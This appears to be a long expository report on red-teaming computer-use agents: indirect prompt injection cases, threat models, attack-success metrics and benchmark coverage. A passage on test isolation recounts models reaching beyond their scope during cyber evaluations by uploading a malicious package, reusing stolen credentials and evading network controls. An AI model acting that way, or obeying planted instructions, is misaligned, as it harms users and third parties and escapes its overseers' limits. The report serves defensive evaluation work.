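# Red-Teaming Computer-Use Agents Before Release: Coverage, Cost and Adaptability

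## What computer-use agents are and how they are red-teamed

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a browser, desktop or phone on someone's behalf. It reads the screen, chooses the next step, and then clicks, types or runs a command. People use these agents for tasks such as filling in forms, collecting information from several websites or installing a program. Anthropic made this ability available to developers in 2024, and OpenAI followed in 2025 with an agent called Operator. Both companies now offer it with their general-purpose models.

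Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses before a real attacker does. Testers attack computer-use agents mostly with text. They put instructions into a web page, document or chat message that the agent will read while working for an honest user, then check whether the agent carries them out. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical case, in which a user asks the agent to install a small software package by following the advice in a forum thread, where a stranger has posted a comment that presents a harmful command as part of the installation. The user may never see the command, but if the agent runs it, the stranger has in effect used the user's computer and needed only a forum account to do so.

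### The agent loop

The model in a computer-use agent takes in text and images and outputs only text, so a second program operates the computer for it. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide for developers, describes the cycle. The program sends the model the user's request and a list of possible actions. The model replies with one or more action requests, such as a screenshot or a left click at a given pixel. The program performs them on a physical or virtual machine and sends back the result. The model then requests further actions, and the cycle continues until it replies in plain text with no action request or the program reaches its step limit. One complete run of the agent on one task is called a rollout.

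In the forum case, the first screenshot might show an empty desktop. The model issues a command to click the browser icon, finds the thread, reads it, opens a terminal, types the installation command and takes another screenshot to check whether it worked. The agent becomes vulnerable when the thread loads, because the model's input then contains the stranger's comment as well as the user's request. Language models do not reliably distinguish instructions they should obey from data they should only read, and Liao and colleagues attribute the vulnerability to this.

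An agent can observe a page in several forms. A screenshot is a picture of the screen. An accessibility tree, which screen-reading software also uses, is a structured text version of the page that lists every link, button and text box. The agent can also receive the page's plain text, which suits long articles. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* recommends reading the tree before taking a screenshot, because the tree often costs less to process and gives the model exact elements to click. Screenshots are better where layout matters or where the tree has gaps, as it often does with embedded video. On one setting, the tree also includes elements outside the visible part of the window, so an agent may read text that a person watching the screen would miss.

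The form in which an agent observes the screen affects how easily an attack works. Liao and colleagues gave agents the accessibility tree along with the screenshot and measured the change in attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which the attacker's goal comes about. The ASR fell from 66% to 54% for an agent built on GPT-4o, and from 31% to 16% for the computer-use version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They guess that models recognise a planted instruction more readily as text than as pixels. However, most agents also completed fewer of their ordinary tasks. Operator's completion rate fell from 77% to 61%, and its ASR, already low, rose slightly.

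Agents' actions also vary, from single clicks and keystrokes to scripts. For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI recommends that developers let the model write short scripts that operate the interface, so that one request can contain many actions, loops and conditions. Anthropic's models can also return several actions at once. Anthropic warns developers who want a person to confirm risky steps to ask before each action in such a batch, because one batch can complete a multistep operation in a single turn.

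### What the harness adds

The harness is all the software around the model. It runs the loop, supplies the screenshots and tools, sets the permissions and applies any safety checks. The application's developer is responsible for much of it. OpenAI leaves sessions, permissions and cleanup to the developer, and advises limits on steps, time or cost. Anthropic adds classifiers, smaller programs that scan what comes back from the screen for likely injections. When a classifier flags one, it steers the model to check whether the instruction came from the user. Microsoft describes a similar check on screenshots in its service. Developers can ask Anthropic to switch the classifiers off, for instance when no human is present to answer, so two products that use the same model may have different defences.

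The results for Operator show how much this can matter. Its harness had one check that looked for injections and another that asked the user to approve critical actions. Liao and colleagues measured an ASR of 7.6% with both checks working and 30.9% when a simulated user approved everything. In a smaller set of 50 high-risk cases, where the agent had to find its own way to the planted text, the injection check stopped 30 attacks and the approval request stopped 3. Five attacks succeeded, compared with 21 when every check was approved. The lower figures assume that the user reads each warning and acts on it, which is optimistic when people hand over a task so that they don't have to watch it. In testing, the victim agent (the agent under attack) is therefore a particular model in a particular harness, and a result for the model alone is weak evidence about a product.

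### Where harm can come from

An agent may do damage because its user wants it to. SafeArena, a benchmark that Liao and colleagues review, tests for this by giving web agents 250 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones. A third party may also cause damage by planting content, as in the forum thread. Sometimes nobody intends harm and the agent makes a mistake. The limitations Anthropic lists for its models include wrong click coordinates, unexpected actions and a tendency to assume, without checking, that an action succeeded. The OS-Harm benchmark covers deliberate misuse, prompt injection and the agent's own misbehaviour.

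The word "injection" can refer to an attack by a malicious user or by a malicious third party. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper about a model trained to attack other models, uses "direct" prompt injection for an attack that the user types to override the developer's instructions, and "indirect" for one that arrives in third-party content such as a search result, a retrieved document or a web page.

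Most red-teaming of computer-use agents concentrates on indirect attacks, for practical reasons. A developer can train a model to refuse a user who asks for help wrecking a computer, but refusal doesn't help in the forum case, because installing a package is a legitimate request and the agent has to read the thread to do it. The attacker also needs no access to the user's account or machine. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SIR*, point out that whoever wrote the content the agent read in effect controls the machine. Injection is also convenient to test, since the tester decides exactly what the planted text should cause and can check for it afterwards. An agent's own mistakes have no outcome chosen in advance to check for, and a programme devoted to injections can miss them.

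### Threat models

A threat model defines what the attacker can do. For indirect prompt injection, it must specify what the attacker can write, what they can see, and whether and how often they can try attacks on the victim agent. An attack success rate (ASR) is hard to interpret without these details, because an agent that withstands one anonymous comment may still fail against an attacker who can revise the comment ten times.

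Liao and colleagues let the attacker write only where a site accepts text from users. The attacker cannot alter the user's request, the agent's prompts or the model's weights, and does not know what the user asked for, so the comment in the forum thread has to suit whatever a reader of that thread would probably want. Several earlier studies gave the attacker control of the whole page, including pop-ups. Liao and colleagues call this unrealistic. It is unrealistic for a large forum, but an attacker who owns a website and can draw agents to it does control the whole page.

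Xiong and colleagues place a similar limit on what the attacker can write, but let it learn from failure. After each attempt, the attacker sees the screens, the actions, the outcome, and any reasoning the model returns to the application. It has no access to the weights, the system prompt or the hidden chain of thought. Wallace and colleagues reveal more to the attacker, but use automatic checks to reject any attack that edits something a real adversary could not edit.

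| | Can write | Can see | Can try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | Forum comments, chat messages, shared files | The page, but neither the user's request nor the agent's run | A fixed text, with no revision |
| Xiong and colleagues | A bounded region, such as a forum post | Screens, actions, outcome and returned reasoning | Up to 10 attempts per case |
| Wallace and colleagues | One tool response or a few unprivileged files | Usually the latest user message; sometimes the full run, often with token probabilities | A limited number of queries |

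Testers usually see more than a real attacker would. An attacker who leaves a comment on a public forum learns very little about its effect. They may receive a stolen file, but if the goal was to delete a folder on a stranger's machine, they may not be able to tell whether it worked. A tester has the full execution trace and can find the step at which the agent became suspicious. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that this is richer feedback than ordinary black-box access, which gives an attacker only inputs and outputs, but they argue that an attacker can practise on an agent they do have access to and use the lessons elsewhere. That is plausible for a product anyone can buy, but less so for a target that runs in a private harness with checks the attacker has never encountered. It also depends on how well attacks transfer from one agent to another.

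Some test conditions favour the attacker in other ways. Liao and colleagues choose cases in which the planted comment matches the user's task, and their injections name particular files on the user's machine, which a real attacker would have to guess. They justify naming files by arguing that a script cannot check a vague goal and that some system files exist on every machine of the same type. Both points are fair, but their percentages describe agents under high-risk conditions and do not estimate how often an ordinary user would be harmed.

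### One exercise from start to finish

To set up an exercise, the tester picks a task for the user and a goal for the attacker. In this example, the task is to install a package called termcolor with the help of a forum post, and the attacker's goal is to delete a folder of security settings. Both need an outcome that a program can verify. Liao and colleagues also confirmed beforehand that their agents could complete the ordinary tasks with no planted text present, since an agent that can't install a package may look safe only because it lacks the skill to carry out the attack.

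The tester runs the agent in a virtual machine, a complete computer simulated in software, which in this case uses the Ubuntu operating system. The virtual machine's browser connects to copies of websites on the tester's own servers, including a forum modelled on Reddit. The user's files are invented, so the agent can't leak a real bank statement.

The tester then uses a script to write the planted comment directly into the copied forum's database, and it appears under the thread like any other comment. The script puts the same text in the same place on every run, which matters when comparing two agents or two versions of one agent.

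The agent then receives the user's request. It starts either at the desktop, where it must find the thread itself, or with the thread already open. Liao and colleagues allowed 50 steps for the first version and 10 for the second. They added the shorter version because weaker agents often never reached the thread, and failing to reach it doesn't show that an agent can resist an attack. The harness records the screenshots and actions as they occur.

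When the run ends, one script checks whether the folder of security settings still exists, and another checks whether the package is installed. Researchers differ on which of the four possible combinations count as a successful attack. The agent's final message is poor evidence because the agent may report a smooth installation without mentioning the deletion.

Finally, the tester restores the virtual machine from a snapshot, a saved copy of its original state, and resets the forum. Otherwise, the folder would already be missing at the start of the next run, and the script would record a success for an attack that never took place. Liao and colleagues ran each of their 864 cases three times per agent, so all of these steps have to work without a person present.

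### Why the test machine must be isolated

A successful attack during red-teaming has real effects on whatever the agent can reach. If the attacker's goal is to steal a file, the agent sends it. Liao and colleagues built their test environment on OSWorld, a desktop test environment whose browser can visit the live web. An agent told to publish a private file could have published it on a real site, so they replaced the live sites with copies.

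Isolation also has to hold when no attacker is involved, as several incidents in 2026 showed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, from September 2026, describes four incidents, covering seven runs, in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests of hacking skill. Each model had to retrieve hidden text from a fictional target and ran without the released product's cybersecurity safeguards. The prompts stated that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

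Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. An internal research model broke into a third party's systems and stopped once it concluded that the systems were real. The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

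Anthropic changed its reading of these events. Its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026), described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been misinformed. By September, Anthropic had found that the models tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and that they pursued the task recklessly. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic still holds that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. The two readings are compatible, and together they suggest that telling a model in the prompt that it has no internet access is no substitute for closing the connection. The July account lists some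 precautions that take little effort, including testing every network path before the evaluation starts, monitoring the logs while it runs, and telling the model which systems are in scope.

Blocking internet access may not be enough either. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that the developer had put controls in place to keep its models off the internet. During cybersecurity tests in July 2026, the models got around these controls and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems in pre-release tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In another case, described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had deliberately given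 Claude Mythos 5 internet access when the model took unauthorised actions online.

None of these tests involved planted instructions, and a model whose task is to break into computers is more likely to do so than one installing a package for a user. But the forum exercise has the same engineering problem, because the machine has to fetch the package from somewhere. OpenAI's isolated test machines could reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and the models reached the internet through it. A tester can close that particular route by storing the few packages a task needs inside the sealed environment, but this makes the environment less like the computer the agent will eventually work on.

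## What counts as a successful attack

A tester can check whether the attacker's goal was achieved, whether the agent finished the user's task, and, from the record of the run, whether the agent tried to follow the planted instructions. Researchers combine these results in different ways and often call the combined measure "attack success", so two studies can report very different percentages for similar behaviour.

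The attempt rate is the share of test cases in which the agent starts to pursue the attacker's goal, whether or not it succeeds. The ASR is the share in which the agent achieves that goal. Joint success also requires the agent to complete the user's task in the same run. The table applies these measures to five possible endings of the forum example, in which the user asks the agent to install a package and the attacker plants a comment with instructions to delete a folder.

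| Ending | Attempt | Attacker's goal | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes the folder and installs the package | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The agent deletes the folder, then runs out of steps | Yes | Yes | No |
| The agent tries to delete the folder, fails, and installs the package | Yes | No | No |
| The agent ignores the comment and installs the package | No | No | No |
| The agent stops as soon as the thread loads | No | No | No |

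The last two endings get the same scores, even though the agent completed the user's task in one and did nothing in the other. To tell them apart, testers report utility under attack, which is the share of user tasks the agent still completes while planted text is present.

### Attempted and completed attacks

Liao and colleagues built 864 cases that show how large the gap between attempted and completed attacks can be. They paired 9 user tasks with 24 attacker goals and wrote each pair in four versions, combining a vague or detailed user request with planted text in code or ordinary language. The attacker goals cover the three properties that computer security traditionally protects. Some breach confidentiality by sending a private file to a stranger, some integrity by deleting or altering files, and some availability by stopping a service or filling the disk.

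In the main experiment, each run started with the planted text already on the screen. The figures below count a case if at least one of three runs qualified.

| Agent | Attempt rate | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 66% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer-use version | 74% | 31% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer-use version | 64% | 43% |
| Operator, with every request approved | 48% | 31% |
| Operator | 14% | 8% |

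The choice of measure changes the ranking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet looks safer than its successor by attack success rate and less safe by attempt rate, because it tried to follow planted instructions more often but was worse at carrying them out.

The gap between the two rates depends heavily on the attacker's goal. In the forum cases, GPT-4o attempted 95% of the integrity attacks, many of which need only one command, and completed 90%. It attempted 88% of the confidentiality attacks but completed none, since these require the agent to open a file, copy its contents and publish them. No agent completed a confidentiality attack through the forum or the shared-file service. Liao and colleagues attribute the gap to the agents' limited ability, and this pattern supports that explanation. Their limit of 10 steps per run probably contributed too, because it leaves less room for mistakes in a longer attack.

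In *WASP*, Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) found an even wider gap on the web. Their benchmark has 84 tests on copies of Reddit and GitLab, a site where programmers share code. The tests combine 21 attacker goals, such as deleting a project or changing the user's email address, with simple user tasks, such as adding a thumbs-up. Each attack is delivered in two formats. Depending on the agent, 16% to 86% of attacks diverted it from the user's task, but at most 17% reached the attacker's goal. OpenAI's o1 had the highest rates of both. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was diverted in 54% of tests and completed the attack in 4%.

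To find where attacks failed, Evtimov and colleagues hand-labelled GPT-4o's actions for one user task and all 21 attacker goals. In nearly half the cases, the agent's first action after reading the planted text served the attacker. In some of these runs, the agent later returned to the user's task. In others, it clicked on unrelated parts of the page while its written reasoning still described the attacker's goal. The researchers call this "security through incompetence", a protection that disappears as agents improve.

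Liao and colleagues later observed this in the 50 high-risk cases where agents had to find the planted text themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an ASR of 50%. In 15 of the 25 failed attacks it never reached the planted text, and in 7 it tried to carry out the attack and failed. Claude Opus 4.5 rarely had either problem, and its ASR was 83%. Claude Opus 4.6 also had an ASR of 50%, but in all 25 failed attacks it recognised the injection and refused to follow it. Judged by ASR alone, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6 would seem equally secure, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet would probably become easier to attack if it became more capable.

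The ASR describes the damage that a particular attack does to a particular agent now, while the attempt rate is a better warning about the next version and also gives defences something to prevent. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) takes the more cautious view and counts any diversion from the user's task as a successful attack. By that rule, an undefended agent fell for 15% to 61% of the attacks in WASP, depending on the model and website, and the proposed defence blocked them all. *ceLLMate* (2025) considers WASP's attacks too weak to test a defence. Its test instead assumes that the attacker already controls the agent completely, and a script performs the harmful steps. The defence, a set of rules that the browser enforces, stopped all 12 attacks, but this result only concerns the harness and doesn't measure how easily the model falls for an injection.

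### Failures that look like resistance

An agent may also avoid an attack because it never read the planted text. Starting the run on the right page makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) points out that one of WASP's tasks, posting a set comment on a GitLab issue, doesn't require the agent to read the issue's description, which contains the attack. The paper's replacement task makes the wording of the comment depend on whether the description mentions a serious loss of data, so the agent has to read it. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) deals with agents that read an instruction but find it too much work. It varies whether the agent can carry out the attack on the same page, one click away or several pages away. If agents resist only at the longer distances, effort is a likelier explanation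 than caution.

A run is harder to classify when the agent stops partway. Claude Sonnet 4.5 halted without explanation in 10 of the 50 high-risk cases that Liao and colleagues inspected. These runs count as safe in the ASR because the attacker did not achieve their goal, but the user is left with a half-finished installation and no warning. An attacker who only wanted to disrupt the user's work would have succeeded.

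An ASR of zero can be a poor sign of security, so testers should also measure utility under attack. When Evtimov and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini in a harness designed to give web content less authority than the user's request, no attack reached its goal. But the agent completed only 30% of the user tasks, compared with at least 75% in another harness, and planted text still diverted it in 54% of the tests. Testers should also measure utility on the same tasks without an attack, since the harness itself may lower it.

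The timing of a refusal also matters. Suppose planted text asks the agent to open a file of account details and send it to a stranger, and the agent opens the file but then recognises the danger and refuses to send it. A check at the end of the run will find no attack, because the stranger has received nothing. But nobody can undo the read, and the file's contents are now part of the model's input. This usually means they have left the user's machine for the model provider's servers, and a later injection in the same run may still extract them. In some of WASP's attacks, the agent has to put private data into a web address and open it, which delivers the data before the agent can refuse at the next step.

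Liao and colleagues' scoring rule for Operator can hide harm done before a run is stopped. They record an attack as failed if Operator's injection check goes off, or if Operator asks for approval while carrying out the attacker's goal. They assume that a person then stops the run, which is reasonable for a deletion that hasn't happened yet, but less so if the agent has already read a private file or finished part of the attack. Testers can avoid this problem by recording each harmful effect separately, along with when it occurred. Some newer work has moved away from a single yes-or-no result. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), for example, measures hijacking at three levels.

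### Whether the user's task must also succeed

Following earlier evaluations, Xiong and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the agent also completes the user's task. One argument for this rule is that such attacks are harder to notice. A user whose package was installed as requested has little reason to look for a missing folder, whereas a failed installation may prompt them to check what happened. A large public competition gave entrants a similar objective, which Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, describes as hijacking an agent without the user noticing. The rule also keeps an automated search for attacks from settling on text that merely confuses the agent.

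A joint measure, which counts an attack as successful only if the agent also completes the user's task, can miss real harm. If an agent deletes the folder and then crashes, the measure treats it as having resisted the attack, so an unreliable agent can again appear secure. A tight step limit makes this worse. In the chat cases where the attacker wanted a private file, Operator finished only 28% of the user tasks within the 10 steps that Liao and colleagues allowed. They attribute low completion rates in this setting partly to the steps that agents spend on the attacker's goal and on safety checks. With 50 steps, Operator and Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the user's task in every successful attack in the high-risk set.

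Joint success is also an imperfect measure of concealment, because an agent could complete both goals and then tell the user what it had done. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that their checks do not show whether the agent warned the user, and they accept that attacks which ruin the user's task are still harmful. Requiring joint success usually made little difference to the success rate in their experiments, but for one automated method against Claude Opus 4.6 it lowered the rate from 20% to 10%.

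The rate at which the attacker's goal is achieved is the better main figure for deciding whether to release an agent, because it includes all the damage the tester set out to detect. Joint success is a useful second figure because it measures the part of that damage users are most likely to miss. A tester who records both outcomes for every run can publish both without further testing.

### State checks and language-model judges

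A state check is a script that examines the machine or website after a run, such as the one that looks for the deleted folder in the forum example. Other state checks test whether a service is still running or whether an attacker's server has received the data. The same final state always gets the same score, however the agent reached it, and planted text can't make the script record a successful attack as a failure.

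State checks also have weaknesses. They suit precise goals, such as deleting a named file, better than vaguer harms. A check at the end of a run can't detect a failed attempt or a file that the agent read and left in place. It may also count an accident as a successful attack, for example if the agent moves a folder for a reason unrelated to the attack. Xiong and colleagues therefore used the record of the run to confirm that the agent had executed the harmful command in the attacks they describe in detail.

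Attempts are a matter of interpretation, so researchers usually have a language model judge them from the record of the run. Liao and colleagues had GPT-4o label each run by whether the agent pursued the attacker's goal or showed an intention to, did nothing related to it, or refused. Evtimov and colleagues gave GPT-4o some worked examples and asked it whether the agent had been diverted from the user's task. An agent that became confused and strayed from the task might count under the second criterion but not the first. The highest rates in the two studies, 86% and 92%, therefore measure slightly different things.

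An injection can also mislead a language model used as a judge, because the record of a run may contain the planted instruction or the agent's reasoning may repeat it. Liao and colleagues criticise the OS-Harm benchmark for relying on a language model to decide whether attacks succeeded, although they rely on one for their attempt rate. A misled judge would distort that rate but not their ASR. Their judge, GPT-4o, was also one of the agents they tested, so it judged its own runs. A sensible precaution is to have people read a sample of the runs and report how often they agree with the judge, especially where the judge and the state check give conflicting results.

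### Repeated attempts

Suppose that a test has N cases. For case i, let aᵢ be 1 if the attacker's goal comes about and 0 if it does not, and let bᵢ be 1 if the agent completes the user's task and 0 if it does not. With Σ for the sum over all the cases:

ASR = (1/N) × Σ aᵢ

Joint success rate = (1/N) × Σ aᵢbᵢ

If the tester makes k attempts at each case, and aᵢᵣ is the result of attempt r on case i, the share of cases that break at least once is:

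ASR@k = (1/N) × Σ max(aᵢ₁, aᵢ₂, …, aᵢₖ)

The maximum is 1 if any attempt on that case succeeded. Joint success within k attempts requires both goals to be met in the same attempt.

Some studies calculate success rates per attempt instead of per case. In the competition that Dziemian describes, the rates cover all 272,000-plus attacks that entrants submitted. These rates include every failed draft, so they depend on how the entrants worked as well as on how secure the agents were. An agent can have a low rate even if a patient attacker would eventually break most of the cases.

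If attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chances of another, ASR@k can be calculated from p, the probability that a single attempt succeeds. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 10%, for example, 10 attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success.

Applying this formula to a whole benchmark also requires every case to be equally hard. If an attack always works on one case and never works on another, the average success rate is 50%, and the formula gives 99.9% after 10 attempts. The true ASR@10 is still 50%. When each case has its own success probability pᵢ, the expected ASR@k is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k over the cases. This can never exceed the formula's result for the average probability, because extra attempts add little to cases where the attack nearly always succeeds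 and nothing to cases where it can never succeed.

Liao and colleagues ran each case three times, and their results show how large the error can be. For GPT-4o, the attack succeeded at least once in 66.2% of cases, at least twice in 54.3% and all three times in 42.3%. These figures average 54.3%, which is the success rate of a single run. If every run had the same independent chance of success, the formula would give an ASR@3 of 90.4%, well above the measured 66.2%, and all three runs would succeed in only 16% of cases. The measured results differ because, in most cases, the attack had the same outcome in all three runs.

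Operator's successes were much less consistent. Its ASR@3 was 7.6%, but the same calculation gives only about 2.9% for a single run, and the attack succeeded all three times in 0.1% of cases. The formula gives 8.5% for three attempts, close to the measured 7.6%. For an agent like this, the number of attempts greatly affects the published rate.

In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published early evidence on repeated attempts in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. It tested an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet that used simulated tools for email, banking and similar work instead of operating a screen. The testers used AgentDojo, a public test framework, after fixing several bugs in its ready-made scenarios. Across five attacker goals, the average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. If every attempt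 in every case had an independent 57% chance of success, the rate after 25 attempts would have been almost exactly 100%, so some cases must have been much harder than others.

The five goals also differed in severity. The mildest was to send a harmless email to a stranger. The most elaborate was to email the user's five largest files to a stranger, delete the originals and send the user a ransom demand. CAISI recommends publishing results for each goal, because an average gives the harmless email as much weight as the ransom. Even a separate result for the ransom goal can hide harm, since an agent that emails the files but refuses to delete them has already leaked them.

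The assumption that attempts are independent is also doubtful outside the laboratory. A moderator may remove a planted comment after the first failure, preventing further attempts. An attacker may learn from each failure, in which case the success rate on the first attempt understates the rate on later ones. But an attacker doesn't need to target one person repeatedly, since a single comment on a busy forum may reach the agents of a thousand users.

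### What a result of zero can show

If an attack fails in all 100 runs of a test, the measured rate is zero, but the true rate may not be. A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. For a true rate p, the chance of 100 failures in a row is (1 − p)^100. The exact two-sided 95% interval ends where this chance falls to 2.5%:

(1 − p)^100 = 0.025, so p = 1 − 0.025^(1/100) ≈ 3.6%

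At a success rate of 3.6%, another hundred independent attempts would have a 97.5% chance of producing at least one success. So even if no attack succeeds in 100 test runs, a persistent attacker might still be almost certain to break the agent. The true rate could also be far lower. At 0.1%, a hundred attempts would have less than a 10% chance of producing any success, but a tester would need about 3,700 runs with no successes to lower the upper end of the interval to 0.1%.

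An attack success rate is less certain when it is measured on fewer cases. Using the Wilson interval, a common approximation, Xiong and colleagues calculate a range of 0% to 7.1% when no attacks succeed in 50 cases. The same method gives roughly 37% to 63% for 25 successes in 50, the result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6 in the high-risk set. A difference of a few percentage points between two agents on 50 cases is therefore weak evidence that one is safer.

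These intervals assume that the runs are independent and share one success rate. A hundred runs of one case provide a good deal of information about that case but very little about others. Even the 864 cases in the benchmark by Liao and colleagues provide less information than 864 independent cases would, because they reuse the same 9 user tasks and 24 attacker goals.

The interval also applies only to the attack that the tester used. The result of 0 in 50 came from a fixed attack on Gemini 3.5 Flash. The adaptive method that Xiong and colleagues developed succeeded in 28% of the same cases within 10 attempts, above the interval's upper end of 7.1%. CAISI found a larger difference in its January 2025 test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and its British counterpart then used some of the user tasks to develop new attacks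 for that model. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had held back for testing.

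## Coverage: which interfaces, harms and techniques are tested

Coverage is how much of the range of possible attacks and harms a test reaches. A test can give a precise result and still have narrow coverage. If every case plants the attack text in a forum comment, adding more cases improves the estimate for forum comments but provides no information about emails. Coverage has several axes, and a test can be broad on one and narrow on another.

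| Axis | What varies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | The kind of system the agent operates | Browser, desktop, phone |
| Channel | The form in which harmful content reaches the model | Text, image, layout |
| Place of injection | Where the attacker puts the content | Forum comment, email, pop-up, shared file |
| Harm | What goes wrong, and who caused it | Stolen file, deleted folder, the agent's own mistake |
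| Technique | How the planted text gets the model to obey it | A false source, disguised text, an appeal to authority |

Even a coarse version of this scheme, with three interfaces, three channels, five places, four harms and 34 techniques (the number in one recent taxonomy), has 3 × 3 × 5 × 4 × 34 = 6,120 combinations. Some of these can't occur, but testing each one a hundred times would take 612,000 runs, so every tester leaves most combinations untested.

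### How 306 cases can fill six cells

*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tests visual prompt injection, in which the planted instructions appear as readable words on the screen. Its 306 cases use copies of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, an email client and Messenger. The instructions appear in a pop-up on the first three and in a message on the other two. A person watching would probably notice them, but the user in this scenario has handed over the task and left. In 55% of cases, the attacker wants the agent both to leak private data and to take an unauthorised action, such as deleting a file. In the rest, the attacker has only one of these goals.

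The grid below sorts the cases by interface and injection point. The counts are calculated from the percentages that Cao and colleagues report. The last two rows are injection points from Liao and colleagues' benchmark.

| Place of injection | Browser only | Desktop | Phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pop-up | 57 | 180 | 0 |
| Email | 20 | 26 | 0 |
| Chat message | 10 | 13 | 0 |
| Forum comment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
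| Shared file | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 306 cases fill 6 of the 15 cells, and 237 of the cases use pop-ups. Another 300 shopping pages with pop-ups would nearly double the benchmark without filling a new cell. Some of the filled cells also contain few cases. If an attack failed in all 10 of the browser cases that use chat messages, the exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate would still extend up to 31%.

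The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic has long since replaced, show how much the mix of cases matters. On the desktop version of the BBC site, no attack succeeded in 180 runs. If those runs were independent, the upper end of the confidence interval would be about 2%. On Messenger, the same agent had an attack success rate (ASR) of 51%. Its ASR was 13% averaged over all 219 desktop cases, but 23% when each of the five sites had equal weight. Neither average is a good estimate for an agent that mainly answers messages.

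Cao and colleagues suggest that the rate was low on the BBC site because pop-ups are unusual there and because the user only wanted a news summary, which doesn't involve private files or sending anything. They tested the effect of the user's task by running Gemini 2.5 Pro on the email site. The agent attempted the attacker's goal in 97% of cases when the user asked for replies to emails, but in only 17% when the user asked for summaries. Coverage therefore also depends on the user tasks a benchmark includes, and the grid above omits them.

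### Harms that need no planted instruction

VPI-Bench covers only harm that begins with a planted instruction. OS-Harm, with 150 desktop tasks, also covers deliberate misuse and the agent's own mistakes. Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* that these three categories leave a gap. An openly harmful request gives the model an easy reason to refuse, and planted instructions in benchmarks are often conspicuously worded. Tests of mistakes usually look for risky habits that may not lead to damage, such as changing a login rule for the whole machine when the task concerned one user.

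The OS-Blind benchmark has 300 tasks in which the user's request is harmless but danger emerges as the agent works. In 159 tasks, the danger is already in the environment, such as a phishing page that imitates a bank. In the other 141, the agent causes harm by completing a normal-looking request, such as forwarding a document that contains passwords. The benchmark records a failure only if something harmful happens, so an agent that opens a phishing page but enters nothing passes. Experts wrote the tasks by hand across 12 categories of harm, which took more than 1,000 person-hours.

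Ding and colleagues ran the same agents on OS-Blind, OS-Harm and the desktop part of VPI-Bench. The two smaller open models in the table had an added prompt telling them to check for harm.

| Agent | OS-Blind | VPI-Bench | OS-Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 65% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 48% | 44% | 9% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 95% | 52% | 37% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 92% | 19% | 41% |

Anthropic released these Claude models in late 2025 and has since released newer ones, so the scores are mainly useful for comparing the benchmarks. The two Claude models look equally safe on OS-Harm but are 25 points apart on OS-Blind. UI-TARS looks safer than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on VPI-Bench and far less safe on OS-Harm. Its low score on VPI-Bench may reflect a lack of skill, because Cao and colleagues found that UI-TARS fell for their attacks but couldn't carry them out.

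The run records show several kinds of failure. In some tasks the agent read a project's instructions and ran the installation script without opening it. In others it noticed the problem and continued, as when Claude Opus 4.5 identified a site as a gambling platform but still wrote a guide to trading strategies for it. Whether this is a safety failure is debatable, since nobody had attacked the agent, and OS-Blind's percentages are therefore not rates of hijacking. They depend partly on its designers' view of what an agent should refuse, and a task counts as failed if any of three runs caused harm.

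When the Claude models did refuse, they nearly always refused at the first step, which is a weakness if the danger only appears later. It also means that the harness can affect whether they refuse. Ding and colleagues placed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a harness where GPT-5 divided the user's request into smaller pieces for it to carry out, and the ASR rose from 73% to 93%. They then retested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 43 tasks that it had refused on its own but carried out in this harness. It caused harm in 28% of the tasks when given the original requests again, compared with 79% when given the list of smaller pieces. Dividing the request seems to hide the purpose that would have made the danger recognisable.

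### Phones and runs that miss the attack

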